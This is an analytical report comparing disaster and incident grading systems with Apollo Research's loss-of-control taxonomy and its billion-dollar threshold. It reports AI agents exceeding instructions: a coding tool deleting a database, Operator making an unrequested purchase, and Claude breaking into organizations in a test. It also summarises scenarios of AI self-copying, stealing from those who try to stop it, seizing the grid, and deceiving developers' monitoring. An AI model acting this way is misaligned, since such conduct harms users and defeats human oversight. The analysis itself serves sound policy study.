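If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Otherwise, it reassesses when it knows more. Officials must always run the test for certain diseases that have spread quickly across borders before, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. They must also run it for any other event that could be of international concern, even one with an unknown cause. The 2024 amendments mention clusters of severe respiratory disease with a new or unknown cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

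Suppose three nurses die of a pneumonia that no laboratory can identify. The government has to notify WHO because the event is serious and unusual, but EM-DAT would list it only if seven more people died or it met another criterion. If a fire at a fireworks factory kills 12 people, EM-DAT lists it, but the government probably won't report it to WHO because the fire can't spread to another country. The WHO test selects events by the harm they could still do, which officials need to know early in an outbreak.

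After WHO is notified of an event, its director-general consults the country concerned and a committee of experts, then decides whether the event is an international emergency. The 2024 amendments add a higher grade, the "pandemic emergency". The disease must have spread widely within several countries, exceeded the capacity of their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require rapid, coordinated international action. Because "high risk" is enough, the director-general can use the grade before hospitals are full. "High risk" is still a stricter condition than the OECD's "may test or exceed".

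### How well does the four-question test work?

WHO commissioned a study of whether governments would agree on which events to report to it. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent ten fictional events to the national offices responsible for notification, and 142 replied. A panel of seven experts assessed the same events. A median of 82% of the offices agreed with the panel on the five events it would have notified, but only 51% agreed on the four it wouldn't have, which is close to chance.

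The offices agreed about obvious cases, such as drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic. They disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue fever, because nobody had defined how large a rise had to be to count as serious. They also often disagreed about whether a risk of international spread was "significant". About 64% of the offices broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, even though it was a clear rule for combining the answers.

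Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tried the test on 175 real events, such as new pathogens and new drug resistance. One investigator answered the four questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The test would have caught 44 of the 46 events they identified, but it would also have flagged 80 of the other 129, nearly two false alarms for every correct one.

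This is a good result for a first alert, because a missed epidemic can kill millions, while a false alarm takes some staff time. WHO also generally can't pass a notification on to other governments unless the event turns out to be an emergency or meets another condition in the treaty. Edelstein and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable as long as governments send few notifications, but warn that they could become a burden if governments send more. The same ratio would be unacceptable for a grade that triggered the shutdown of a power grid.

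The investigator's answers about whether an event was serious matched the experts' verdicts only about half the time, compared with 81% for spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions. The 96% may partly reflect how rare restrictions are, since someone who always answered no would usually be right. The study had only one investigator, so it can't show how much different people would disagree.

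In a survey of 133 national offices by Anema, Druyts and colleagues, reported in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, 95% found the test always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify. While 88% called it fully relevant to smallpox, only 45% said the same of chemical contamination. Half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. An AI scale modeled on this test might likewise be less relevant to kinds of incident its designers did not have in mind.

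The larger problem is that governments may not want to notify. Some offices told Anema and colleagues that they worried about causing alarm, attracting the media or provoking trade restrictions, and 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices first. In Britain, the UK Health Security Agency assesses the event with its disease experts, and the health department must approve the notification before it goes out, according to *International Health Regulations 2005*, official guidance updated in September 2025. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the event, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. To limit that delay, the treaty requires countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

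### Grading a cyberattack before it does damage

Hackers can spend months inside a network before they steal or break anything, so governments also grade cyberattacks partly by what might follow. The US schema, published by the White House in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 41, has six levels. Level 0 is for unsubstantiated or inconsequential events. Levels 1 to 4 depend on the likelihood and size of an incident's impact on public health, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence. An impact is unlikely at Level 1 and possible at Level 2, while a "demonstrable" impact is likely at Level 3 and a "significant" impact is likely at Level 4. Level 5 is for imminent threats to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives.

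Incidents at Level 3 or above count as significant, and the federal agencies form a group to coordinate their response. The schema can therefore trigger a response before the attackers have done any harm. But it sets no numerical thresholds, and two officials could easily disagree about whether a likely impact is demonstrable or significant.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a more detailed scoring system based on the schema. It scores each incident from 0 to 100, using a weighted average of eight factors, including the effect on services, the location of the activity in the network, the type of attacker and the potential impact. Another factor, recoverability, ranges from a predictable recovery with existing resources to no possible recovery, for example after someone has published stolen data. This gives irreversible harm its own grade, unlike the conventions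 for fires and epidemics, but it doesn't cover whether anyone can stop the attacker.

Averaging the factors is questionable because an incident that nobody can reverse may still get a modest score if it has affected few services so far. INES instead takes the highest rating, so good results in some areas can't offset a bad result in another. The INES method is safer for loss of control, where one fact (that nobody can switch the system off) may matter more than everything else.

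Britain's National Cyber Security Centre grades incidents in six categories, with Category 1 the most serious. Category 5 includes an attack on a small organization, a considerable risk to a medium-sized one, and "preliminary indications" of an attack on a large one or the government. The scale thus uses the victim's size as a proxy for the harm that could follow, which requires less guesswork than the US schema. The category also affects who leads the response, such as local police in Category 6.

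### Britain's hurricane scale for cyberattacks

The UK also has a scale for the economic damage of a cyberattack. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a nonprofit set up with support from the insurance industry, rates major incidents from Category 1 to Category 5, as hurricanes are rated. According to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*, the CMC considers events that could cost more than £100 million, affect several organizations and leave enough data for an assessment. A committee chaired by Ciaran Martin, the former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, decides the category.

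The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) categorizes an event by the total loss and the number of organizations affected. An organization counts as affected if its UK operations lost at least £1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. The total includes the costs of business interruption, data recovery, incident response, ransoms and effects on other companies. It leaves out fines, legal liability and harm to individuals, partly because those figures aren't available soon after an event.

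The CMC completed two assessments in 2025, according to RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre*. The first covered the April attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* reported an estimated cost of £270 million to £440 million. The CMC treated the two attacks as one event, partly because the same group claimed responsibility for both. Like the reinsurers' hours clause, this grouping can decide the outcome, since attacks counted separately might each get a lower category, or fall below £100 million and get none.

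The other assessment covered the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production for weeks from late August. The CMC put it in Category 3, estimating that it cost about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations, many of them suppliers. Wells (2025) gives the modeled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. That whole range is within the Category 3 band for losses, which NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) gives as £1 billion to £5 billion. As with Britain's National Risk Register, wide bands make the category fairly robust to errors in the estimate.

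The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) aims to publish its ratings within 30 days, according to techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched*, but its rating of the Jaguar Land Rover incident took almost two months. Almost two months is too slow for responders but fast compared with most estimates of economic damage. In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025) urges American and other policymakers to copy the CMC's model.

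The number of affected organizations is a useful addition because it distinguishes a large loss at one company from the same loss spread across an industry, and because investigators can often count victims before anyone knows the full cost. But the scale doesn't measure potential, and it can give a low grade to an event that worried millions of people. In 2023, hackers who exploited the file transfer software MOVEit hit more than 2,000 organizations and exposed the personal data of about 64 million people. When the CMC tested its method on past attacks, it found that the most talked-about ones were not necessarily the costliest, Computer Weekly reported. That is a fair correction when judging economic harm, but the number of people whose data was exposed is a better measure of how far an attacker got.

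### When must a bank report?

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". The incident must have affected critical services, and it must also meet at least two of these thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
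| Clients | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical service |
| Countries | An impact in at least two EU member states |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |
| Reputation | Any one of several signs, including media coverage |
| Data | Damage to, loss of or improper access to data that harms the business or its compliance with the rules |

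Effects on trading partners or transactions can also meet the first threshold. Combining a percentage with a fixed number, as the EU Solidarity Fund also does, catches both an outage that disables a small bank and one that affects only 3% of a very large bank's clients. Requiring two thresholds prevents one odd figure from making an incident major, but some of the thresholds are easy to meet. €100,000 is a small sum for a large bank, and media coverage depends partly on what else is in the news.

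A successful malicious break-in that could lead to data losses counts as major without meeting a second threshold, even if the firm can't yet find any damage, because such access poses serious risks and may spread to other firms under the regulation's rationale. As with the smallpox rule, one confirmed occurrence is enough. A firm may also report a serious cyber threat before any incident occurs, if the threat is likely to materialize and could affect critical functions.

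DORA also has a rule for adding up small incidents. Suppose a faulty update takes down a bank's payment app for 90 minutes in March, affecting 6% of the app's clients and costing the bank €60,000. In June, the same fault affects a different 6% and costs another €60,000. Neither outage meets any threshold, assuming the media didn't notice. Together, they affected 12% of clients and cost €120,000, which makes them one major incident. The rule applies to incidents that happen at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause, and most firms must check for them every month. EM-DAT has no such rule, so it would omit two bus crashes that involved the same faulty brakes and killed six people each. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows DORA's rule for AI, along with the list of diseases that governments must always report.

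The regulation sets more careful rules for measuring time than most disaster databases do, so two banks with the same outage should record the same number of hours. A firm measures duration from when the incident occurs until it is resolved. If the firm can't tell when the incident began, it measures from detection. If it later finds out that the incident began earlier, it uses the time in its logs.

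### Who has to judge what?

Each of these systems has something that the disaster databases lack, and somebody has to make a difficult judgment to use it.

| System | What it adds | The difficult judgment | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INES | Lost safeguards, provisional ratings | How bad the event could have been, and how many independent layers were left | A national official |
| Health regulations | Diseases that need only one case, risk of spread | Whether an event is serious, unusual or likely to spread | The country's own health authorities |
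| US cyber schema and CISA score | Likely future harm, recoverability | How probable and how large the harm is | Federal agencies |
| CMC | Number of organizations affected | How much was lost, and which attacks belong together | An independent committee |
| DORA | Break-ins without visible damage, adding up related incidents | Whether a service is critical, and whether two incidents have the same cause | The firm that had the incident |

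The evidence on how well people make these judgments comes mostly from health. It suggests that people agree about extreme cases and disagree about middling ones. Short lists of events that always count avoid much of this difficulty, but they work only for dangers that people have anticipated, so the health regulations also need the four questions.

The grade can also depend on who assigns it. A bank that classifies its own outage has a reason to decide that the service wasn't critical, and a government that assesses its own outbreak may worry about losing tourists. The CMC has less at stake in any one rating, but it depends on others for data and can't force a victim to provide them. An AI developer would have the same conflict of interest as the bank, and the technical knowledge to argue for a lower grade.

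The systems also treat intent in opposite ways, which makes incidents caused by AI agents hard to classify under either. INES excludes malicious acts, while DORA's strictest rule applies only to "malicious" access. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a bank while carrying out a harmless instruction, much as Claude broke into three organizations during a test. If malice requires a person who meant harm, the break-in doesn't trigger DORA's strictest rule, and the bank has to grade it by criteria such as the number of clients affected, the duration and the financial loss. If a criminal had reached the same files by the same route, the break-in would immediately count as a major incident.

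## Can the US billion-dollar threshold mark where AI loss of control begins?

The Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA), a 2011 US government study, counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it costs $1 billion. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research adjusted this threshold for inflation to about $1.4 billion and made it the lower boundary of Bounded loss of control, the middle of their three degrees. They call anything below it a Deviation, which they conclude isn't really loss of control, so in their scheme the threshold marks where loss of control begins.

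The billion-dollar threshold is a defensible way to identify AI incidents that have become national economic problems. It doesn't work well as a marker of lost control, because an incident's cost is weak evidence of whether anyone can stop it. It was also one of several thresholds in the SNRA, and most of the others would put the boundary much lower.

### Twenty-three kinds of national-level event

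President Obama ordered the assessment in 2011 as part of a new system for national preparedness, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) led the work. The terms of reference, DHS's *Strategic National-level Risk Assessment (SNRA)* (2011), allowed four weeks for the first version and said the events would be "generally catastrophic in nature".

The official summary, DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), lists 23 kinds of event: nine natural hazards, four kinds of accident and ten kinds of attack. DHS estimated how often each might happen and how much harm it could do, to help officials decide which capabilities the country needed. For these estimates, DHS had to define the smallest event of each kind that mattered. The table shows most of the definitions.

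| Event | What makes it national-level |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | More than $100 million in direct economic losses |
| Foot-and-mouth disease in livestock | Any accidental introduction into a US state |
| Accidental food contamination | At least 100 people in hospital and a response by several states |
| Accidental chemical release | One death off site, or one death anywhere if people nearby have to evacuate or shelter |
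| Dam failure | One death |
| Armed assault or explosives attack | One death or injury |
| Cyberattack on physical infrastructure | One death or $100 million in losses |
| Cyberattack on data | $1 billion in losses |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Any successful attack, even without casualties |

DHS's thresholds include a dam failure that kills one person but not a flood that kills 20 people and does $90 million of damage. Some of these differences have a clear reason. According to *SNRA 2011 Unclassified Documentation of Findings* (2011), food poisoning kills an estimated 3,000 Americans a year and hospitalizes 128,000. Health services routinely deal with most of it, so DHS counted only exceptional outbreaks. It set no minimum for chemical or nuclear attacks because they could shake the country without killing anyone.

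Foot-and-mouth disease has no minimum either, although it hardly affects people. DHS relied on a model of an outbreak starting in one California herd of 2,000 dairy cows. The median cost was $2.3 billion if detection took seven days and $69 billion if it took as many as 22. One infected herd is enough to count because the eventual cost depends so heavily on how quickly somebody notices the disease.

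### Where the thresholds came from

DHS called the choice of thresholds one of the project's most significant challenges. The analysts looked for a common threshold but concluded that none could work for every hazard, because events test a country in different ways. They found "no one objective or context-independent answer" and relied on their "best, but human, judgment".

In the same appendix, the analysts called many other choices "equally valid", but this remark covers the entry thresholds only indirectly and is not an admission that they were arbitrary. The analysts were discussing how severe a disaster planners should prepare for, such as one worse than 95% or 99% of the others. They explained that the levels in their charts followed from the data and reporting thresholds of the first edition, and that the main reasons for this choice were the available data and the department's past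 practice. They did hope that wider consultation would improve the entry thresholds too.

The analysts also kept the thresholds low because data were scarce. Some reviewers objected that many people would not consider such events catastrophic, and pointed to the higher minimum on NOAA's list of billion-dollar weather disasters. The analysts replied that a higher threshold leaves fewer past incidents to estimate from. Their thresholds gave them 173 historical earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires.

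By their estimate, about seven natural events a year would qualify as "national-level", including rare ones such as pandemics and tsunamis. Around 40% of these would kill nobody, half would kill at least two people, and one in a hundred would kill about 1,000 or more. The threshold is therefore much lower than its name implies, and far below the catastrophes described in the terms of reference.

In an example from the documentation, ten incidents in ten years kill 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 200 people, an average of 22.5 deaths a year. If only incidents with at least 100 deaths count, nine of the ten are excluded, but the average falls only to 20 deaths a year. The average number of deaths per incident rises from 22.5 to 200. A high threshold therefore has fairly little effect on estimates of total damage, but it greatly changes the number of incidents and their apparent severity. Anyone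 who wants to know whether AI incidents are becoming more common needs the number of incidents.

In its 2015 draft update, DHS put the higher threshold for droughts and winter storms at $1 billion and used the same figure for space weather. The drought and winter storm data came from NOAA's billion-dollar records, which may help explain the figure. DHS counted a physical attack on the power grid as national-level if it cut the power in at least one metropolitan area for three hours or more, regardless of cost. Its best estimate of the cost of such an attack was only $46 million. The update stayed unpublished for years until PEER, a nonprofit that supports public employees who work on the environment, sued FEMA to get it released.

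### From 130 works to 12 prices

To develop their taxonomy, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments about how AI might escape control. They looked for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. They kept a scenario if it met any of four definitions of loss of control, including those in the EU's Code of Practice and the International AI Safety Report. This left 40 scenarios.

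They then dropped every scenario whose outcome was too vague to price, which left 12. They found existing cost estimates for events similar to about half of these, and made rough calculations for the rest. In one scenario, AI systems take over the electricity grid and cause long blackouts. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the US and the EU would go unmet for three months. They multiplied the missing electricity by $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, an estimate of what a long outage costs customers, and took the midpoint of the results, about $2.26 trillion.

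The table gives all 12 prices. The scores come from the formula explained below, applied to those prices.

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself, steals billions of dollars and ruins anyone who tries to stop it | $3 billion | 64 |
| AI email assistants make Americans more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| Long blackouts in the US and the EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
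| AI-directed weapons draw China and other powers into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| An AI security system paralyzes hospitals, ports and banks | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An engineered pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An engineered pandemic that kills about 30% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

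This is a small sample, and half of it comes from two works. Extinction may also be overrepresented. Stix and colleagues point out that it was easier to price than most other outcomes, so it was more likely to pass their last filter.

They sorted the 12 scenarios with two boundaries. The four extinction scenarios are Strict loss of control, and the other eight are Bounded. No scenario in the literature was a Deviation, so they used two real events for that category. In one, an AI coding tool deleted a company's database after its user told it not to change anything. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

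### Turning dollars into a score

Stix and colleagues plotted the scenarios on a graph with severity on one axis and persistence on the other, both from 0 to 100. The score on each axis is

100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The base-10 logarithm (log10) of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to get that number. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and that of a million is 6. A loss of $1 has a logarithm of 0 and scores 0. A loss of $550 trillion (5.5 × 10^14 dollars), slightly more than the estimated cost of human extinction, has a logarithm of about 14.74 and scores 100.

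The logarithm of a $1.4 billion loss is 9.146. Dividing by 14.74 and multiplying by 100 gives 62, the boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control. A loss of $140 million, the SNRA's threshold for floods after the same inflation adjustment, scores 55. A loss of $30 billion scores 71.

Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points anywhere on the scale, which is sensible when the estimates are so rough. For the scenario in which an AI security system paralyzes the country, Stix and colleagues extrapolated from two hurricanes, as if each had struck the entire US, and got costs of $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion. The second estimate is about 20 times the first but scores only nine points higher.

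However, the scale makes enormous differences look modest. Bounded loss of control covers scores from 62 to nearly 100, so it includes both a theft of $1.5 billion and a plague that kills more than two billion people. Stix and colleagues expect later research to divide the category further.

### One figure for two axes

In the taxonomy, persistence includes the difficulty of stopping both the AI system and whatever it has already set off. Stix and colleagues compare it to the difficulty of halting a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones up again.

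They had no separate measure of this difficulty, which the scenarios rarely describe in detail, so they used the same sum of money for both axes. Every point is therefore on the diagonal, and the graph contains no more information than a ranked list of those sums.

They justify this by arguing that harm which is hard to interrupt lasts longer, and longer-lasting harm costs more. They cite evidence from blackouts, heat waves, recessions and banking crises. The evidence is reasonable, since a blackout will usually cost more if it lasts twice as long. But it doesn't show that a costly event was hard to stop, because the event may have been short and very large.

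The formula can't show separately that an event was large and that it was soon over, as one of the SNRA's own examples illustrates. The section on cyberattacks in the working papers for the updated *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) describes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading wiped about $1 trillion off US share prices within minutes. The stocks recovered. Entering $1 trillion into the formula gives 81 for severity and 81 for persistence, nearly as high as the three months of blackouts. An economist could fairly object that a brief fall in share prices isn't a loss of $1 trillion and that the true cost was far smaller, but correcting the figure to reflect the recovery would lower the severity score as well as the persistence score.

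The opposite mistake, underrating an incident because it causes less financial damage, matters more for AI. In the $3 billion scenario, an AI system runs illicit copies of itself and empties the bank accounts of people who try to stop it. It is one of the most persistent systems in the sample, yet it has the lowest persistence score because it steals relatively little. If it had stolen $300 million, it would have been just as hard to contain, but it would be classified as a Deviation, which Stix and colleagues define as "relatively easy to contain".

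A self-copying system that had cost almost nothing so far would have a persistence score near zero. Even if its persistence were measured separately, it would be unclear where the system belonged on the graph. Stix and colleagues place Deviation in the lower left corner, Strict loss of control in the upper right, and Bounded loss of control between them, but they do not discuss events that are high on one axis and low on the other.

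Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always economically equivalent, but consider them nearly so for the 12 scenarios they plotted. This is plausible for most of them, since people who write about AI catastrophes tend to imagine disasters that become huge because nobody can stop them. But a scale for real incidents also has to work for the exceptions, especially small incidents that nobody can stop, because early warning is most important for those.

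Money is also a poor measure of permanent disempowerment, in which humanity can no longer decide its own future. Two of the four extinction scenarios come from works about this outcome. Both works consider extinction a likely form of it, so Stix and colleagues priced the scenarios as extinction. But if people survived in comfort under AI systems they could never remove, the economic loss might be zero. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment without extinction out of their study because it is so uncertain.

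### Twelve scenarios and an empty stretch

Stix and colleagues found no scenario priced below $1.4 billion and inferred that the term "loss of control" doesn't cover smaller events. There is some support for this inference, because one of the four definitions they used as a filter, from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, is broad enough to admit quite minor malfunctions, yet they found none.

But they had chosen works that discuss the implications of future AI progress and the abilities that could undermine control. Researchers in this field write mostly about catastrophes, because that is what worries them. Someone who read only about nuclear meltdowns would find few descriptions of faulty valves, but would be wrong to conclude that reactor operators can ignore them. Because the scenarios reflect what people fear, they are weak evidence of where loss of control begins.

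Even if the absence of small scenarios meant something, it would not support a threshold of $1.4 billion in particular, because all 12 scenarios are also above $140 million, $14 million and $14,000. Stix and colleagues give conflicting figures for the least costly scenario, but both exceed $1.4 billion. In a footnote, they put the least costly plotted scenario at $30 billion, about 21 times the threshold. In their appendix, they estimate one scenario at $3 billion and another at $6.32 billion a year. The appendix is probably the better guide because it shows how they reached each estimate, and it puts the least costly scenario at about twice the threshold.

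Where the boundary falls therefore depends entirely on the SNRA. Stix and colleagues call it a "principled boundary" because they think it excludes events with limited harm and easy containment. The SNRA's thresholds do exclude some events with limited harm, but they do not consider containment. DHS included earthquakes, which nobody can contain and which stop by themselves, on the basis of damage alone.

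Costs can also exceed the threshold without any loss of control. If a bank instructs an AI system to make a reckless investment and the system loses $2 billion by following that instruction, the bank could still have stopped it at any time. Anyone applying the threshold would first need a separate test for whether people could direct, modify or shut down the system. With that test in place, the $1.4 billion measures how much the failure cost.

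### Why the highest threshold?

Stix and colleagues state that they chose the highest of the SNRA's economic thresholds. They had a reason to use an American source, since most of the scenarios are set in the US or in no particular country. The figure is a reasonable measure of national economic importance. $1.4 billion is about $4 per American, roughly twice FEMA's per capita indicator.

It is less clear why the threshold for attacks on data should apply to every kind of AI incident. Two of the 12 scenarios involve disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid. The SNRA's threshold for a cyberattack on physical infrastructure is one death or $100 million. If an AI system shut down part of the grid and caused $500 million in losses, the incident would be a national-level event under the infrastructure threshold but a Deviation under Apollo Research's.

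The update adds a comparison with an even lower cost, what DHS describes as a typical attack on the grid. The attack causes a three-hour blackout in one metropolitan area, costs $46 million and scores 52 on Apollo Research's scale. DHS officials thus considered an event national-level at about a thirtieth of the cost that Stix and colleagues require.

DHS gave no reason for the $1 billion threshold in either its summary of data attacks or its appendix on thresholds. It noted that small attacks happen every day and that it wanted to include only attacks with a major national impact. Its reasoning about food poisoning was similar, using routine cases to justify a high threshold. Data losses were also very uneven. A Verizon report on 141 breaches in 2009 found an average of about 1.4 million lost records per breach but a median of only 1,082, so a high threshold could exclude most breaches and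 still cover most of the lost records.

Neither argument transfers well to AI loss of control. Minor break-ins by AI agents became news in 2026 partly because they were new, so there was little routine background to exclude. When DHS's analysts were short of data, they lowered their thresholds to have more cases to study. Stix and colleagues had even less data, but they chose the highest threshold available, which leaves no real cases to test it with. They wrote in November 2025 that no AI event seen so far had reached the scale of their scenarios.

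Foot-and-mouth disease is arguably a closer precedent than a data breach for an AI system that copies itself. Both can spread unnoticed, and the final cost of each depends on how soon somebody finds out. DHS counted a foot-and-mouth outbreak as national-level from the first infected herd, without waiting for it to cost $1 billion.

### The price of a death

DHS refused to convert deaths into dollars. It reported six kinds of harm separately: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. DHS considered combining them into one measure infeasible and left officials to weigh them.

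The assessment did combine some of its measures of harm to estimate distress. The formula in the working papers adds five distressed people for each death, one for each injury and one for every two people forced from their homes, then multiplies the total by up to 1.3 if the type of event is unfamiliar. The result is still a number of people, and the assessment does not equate any number of deaths with a sum of money.

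Stix and colleagues needed such a conversion to place every scenario on one scale. For the worst pandemic, they multiplied 2 billion to 2.8 billion deaths by $50,000, a value per life they took from the legal scholar Richard Posner. For human extinction, they averaged Posner's estimate of $600 trillion with the world's total wealth, $487 trillion. At $50,000 per life, $600 trillion is equivalent to 12 billion deaths, about 1.5 times the world's population.

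If the same value of $50,000 per death applied at the lower boundary, $1.4 billion would equal 28,000 deaths. An AI incident that killed 27,000 people and did no other damage would be a Deviation, a category meant for "some harm or inconvenience". Under the SNRA, a dam failure is a national-level event if it kills even one person. Stix and colleagues did not apply the value to this boundary, and they would surely not want this result, but the scale has no other way to count deaths that don't disrupt the economy.

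A higher value for each life would help. At $10 million, which is closer to what US regulators use, the boundary would equal 140 deaths. But the same change would raise the cost of the worst pandemic 200-fold, to $24 quadrillion, well past the top of the scale. Stix and colleagues would have to recalibrate the whole graph, and the result would depend heavily on a value that people dispute on moral as well as technical grounds.

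They didn't price deaths consistently across the scenarios either. For the smaller pandemic, they used two estimates of what COVID-19 cost the world economy, without adding $50,000 for each person who died. For the conflict with China, they counted the loss of trade but left out the direct cost of the fighting, which they acknowledge makes the estimate conservative. None of this affects how they sorted the 12 scenarios, because all these costs are far above the boundary, but it would matter for an incident that cost $800 million and killed 60 people.

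Stix and colleagues concede that money may not be the perfect proxy. They suggest that later researchers could score the damage to each affected person's health from 0 to 1, or could measure wellbeing. Either would better account for people who suffer without losing much money, such as the residents of a poor city who have no water for a week, but neither would measure persistence.

### Accidents and events that never end

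The billion-dollar threshold comes from a category that excludes most AI loss of control. When DHS asked intelligence experts in 2011 how often attacks on data might cost $1 billion or more, it told them to consider only attacks that a person had caused intentionally, not accidental breaches or equipment failures. DHS later renamed the category from "cyber attack" to "cyber event" after complaints about the name, but the 2015 working papers keep the restriction. The category would therefore exclude an incident in which an AI agent destroys data while pursuing a harmless task.

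In the SNRA, DHS set no monetary threshold for any of its four kinds of accident. The threshold is one death for dam failures and chemical releases, 100 people in hospital for food contamination, and core damage that releases radiation for nuclear reactors. This weakens the argument that a threshold for attacks can serve just as well for accidents because $1 billion is the same amount of money whoever is to blame. If harm that nobody meant an AI system to cause counts as an accident, the SNRA offers closer models than the one Stix and colleagues chose.

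The experts estimated how often attacks above $1 billion might happen, but according to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* they could not agree on the consequences. DHS left the estimates of deaths, injuries and economic damage blank. The analysts had set the $1 billion threshold in advance, and the study produced no loss estimates that could confirm it was the right one.

The DHS assessment that supplied the taxonomy's lower boundary also covered only events that end, so it could not have included Strict loss of control, which is permanent by definition. Stix and colleagues set the upper boundary themselves, at existential catastrophe. They found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature and describe their figure as illustrative.

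The beginning may be unclear as well. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can set in unnoticed, so that nobody can say when it started, and that the world may already be on course for a disaster whose damage has not yet appeared. They also suggest that some Deviations could be early warnings of something worse. These points are sound, but they create a problem for the threshold, because there is no cost to measure until the damage appears. Until then, an event that is already beyond anyone's control remains a Deviation.

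### How exact does the boundary need to be?

Stix and colleagues write that none of their boundaries is exact, and that the taxonomy is meant to give people intuitions for discussing the subject. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study, describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp". Much of the criticism above would be unfair if the taxonomy were only a vocabulary. Policymakers need words that separate a deleted database from the end of humanity, and the three categories provide them.

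In the same summary, however, Apollo Research recommends different legal obligations, standards and responses for each degree. A lawyer at an AI company would then want to know whether an incident was a Deviation or a Bounded loss of control, and an approximate answer would not be enough.

The email scenario shows how easily a classification could change. An AI email assistant makes many people anxious about writing to each other, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues assumed that it would raise the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder by one percentage point, from about 20%. That is 2.74 million more people with medical costs of $2,305 each, or $6.32 billion a year. If they had assumed a rise of 0.2 points, the yearly cost would have been about $1.26 billion and the scenario would have been a Deviation. Counting two years of costs instead of one would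 have made it Bounded again. No health survey could reliably attribute a change of 0.2 points to one piece of software.

The costs of real incidents would be easier to estimate than those of fictional ones, but the estimates would still be too uncertain to classify incidents near Apollo Research's boundary. The top of the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimated cost range for the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op was about 1.6 times the bottom. With the same uncertainty, any incident with a central estimate between roughly $1.1 billion and $1.8 billion could fall on either side of the boundary. The estimate would also take weeks, during which the company would not know which obligations applied.

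## What thresholds do AI laws and other proposed scales use?

Some AI companies already have legal duties that begin at a threshold, and most of these duties don't depend on a slow estimate of costs. In California, one injury is enough to make a loss of control reportable, and in the EU one death can be enough. But California's law mostly doesn't cover a model that has escaped and hasn't yet hurt anyone. Two of the three scales researchers have proposed handle that case better, but they rely on words like "widespread" that nobody has defined with a number.

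### One injury in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on September 29, 2025, covers "frontier" models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or unauthorized changes to or copying of them, results in death or bodily injury.
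- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The deception rule is the only one that covers an event without harm.

The California Legislature did not define "loss of control" in its law. The law's definition of catastrophic risk instead refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which suggests that the model must act to escape control. Loss of control may be broader, since people can also lose control through their own mistakes. If an agent injured somebody while following a badly written instruction, its developer could argue that the agent had been under control throughout, and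 a regulator would have little basis in the law for disputing this. The EU Code's wording, which concerns whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, would leave less room for that argument.

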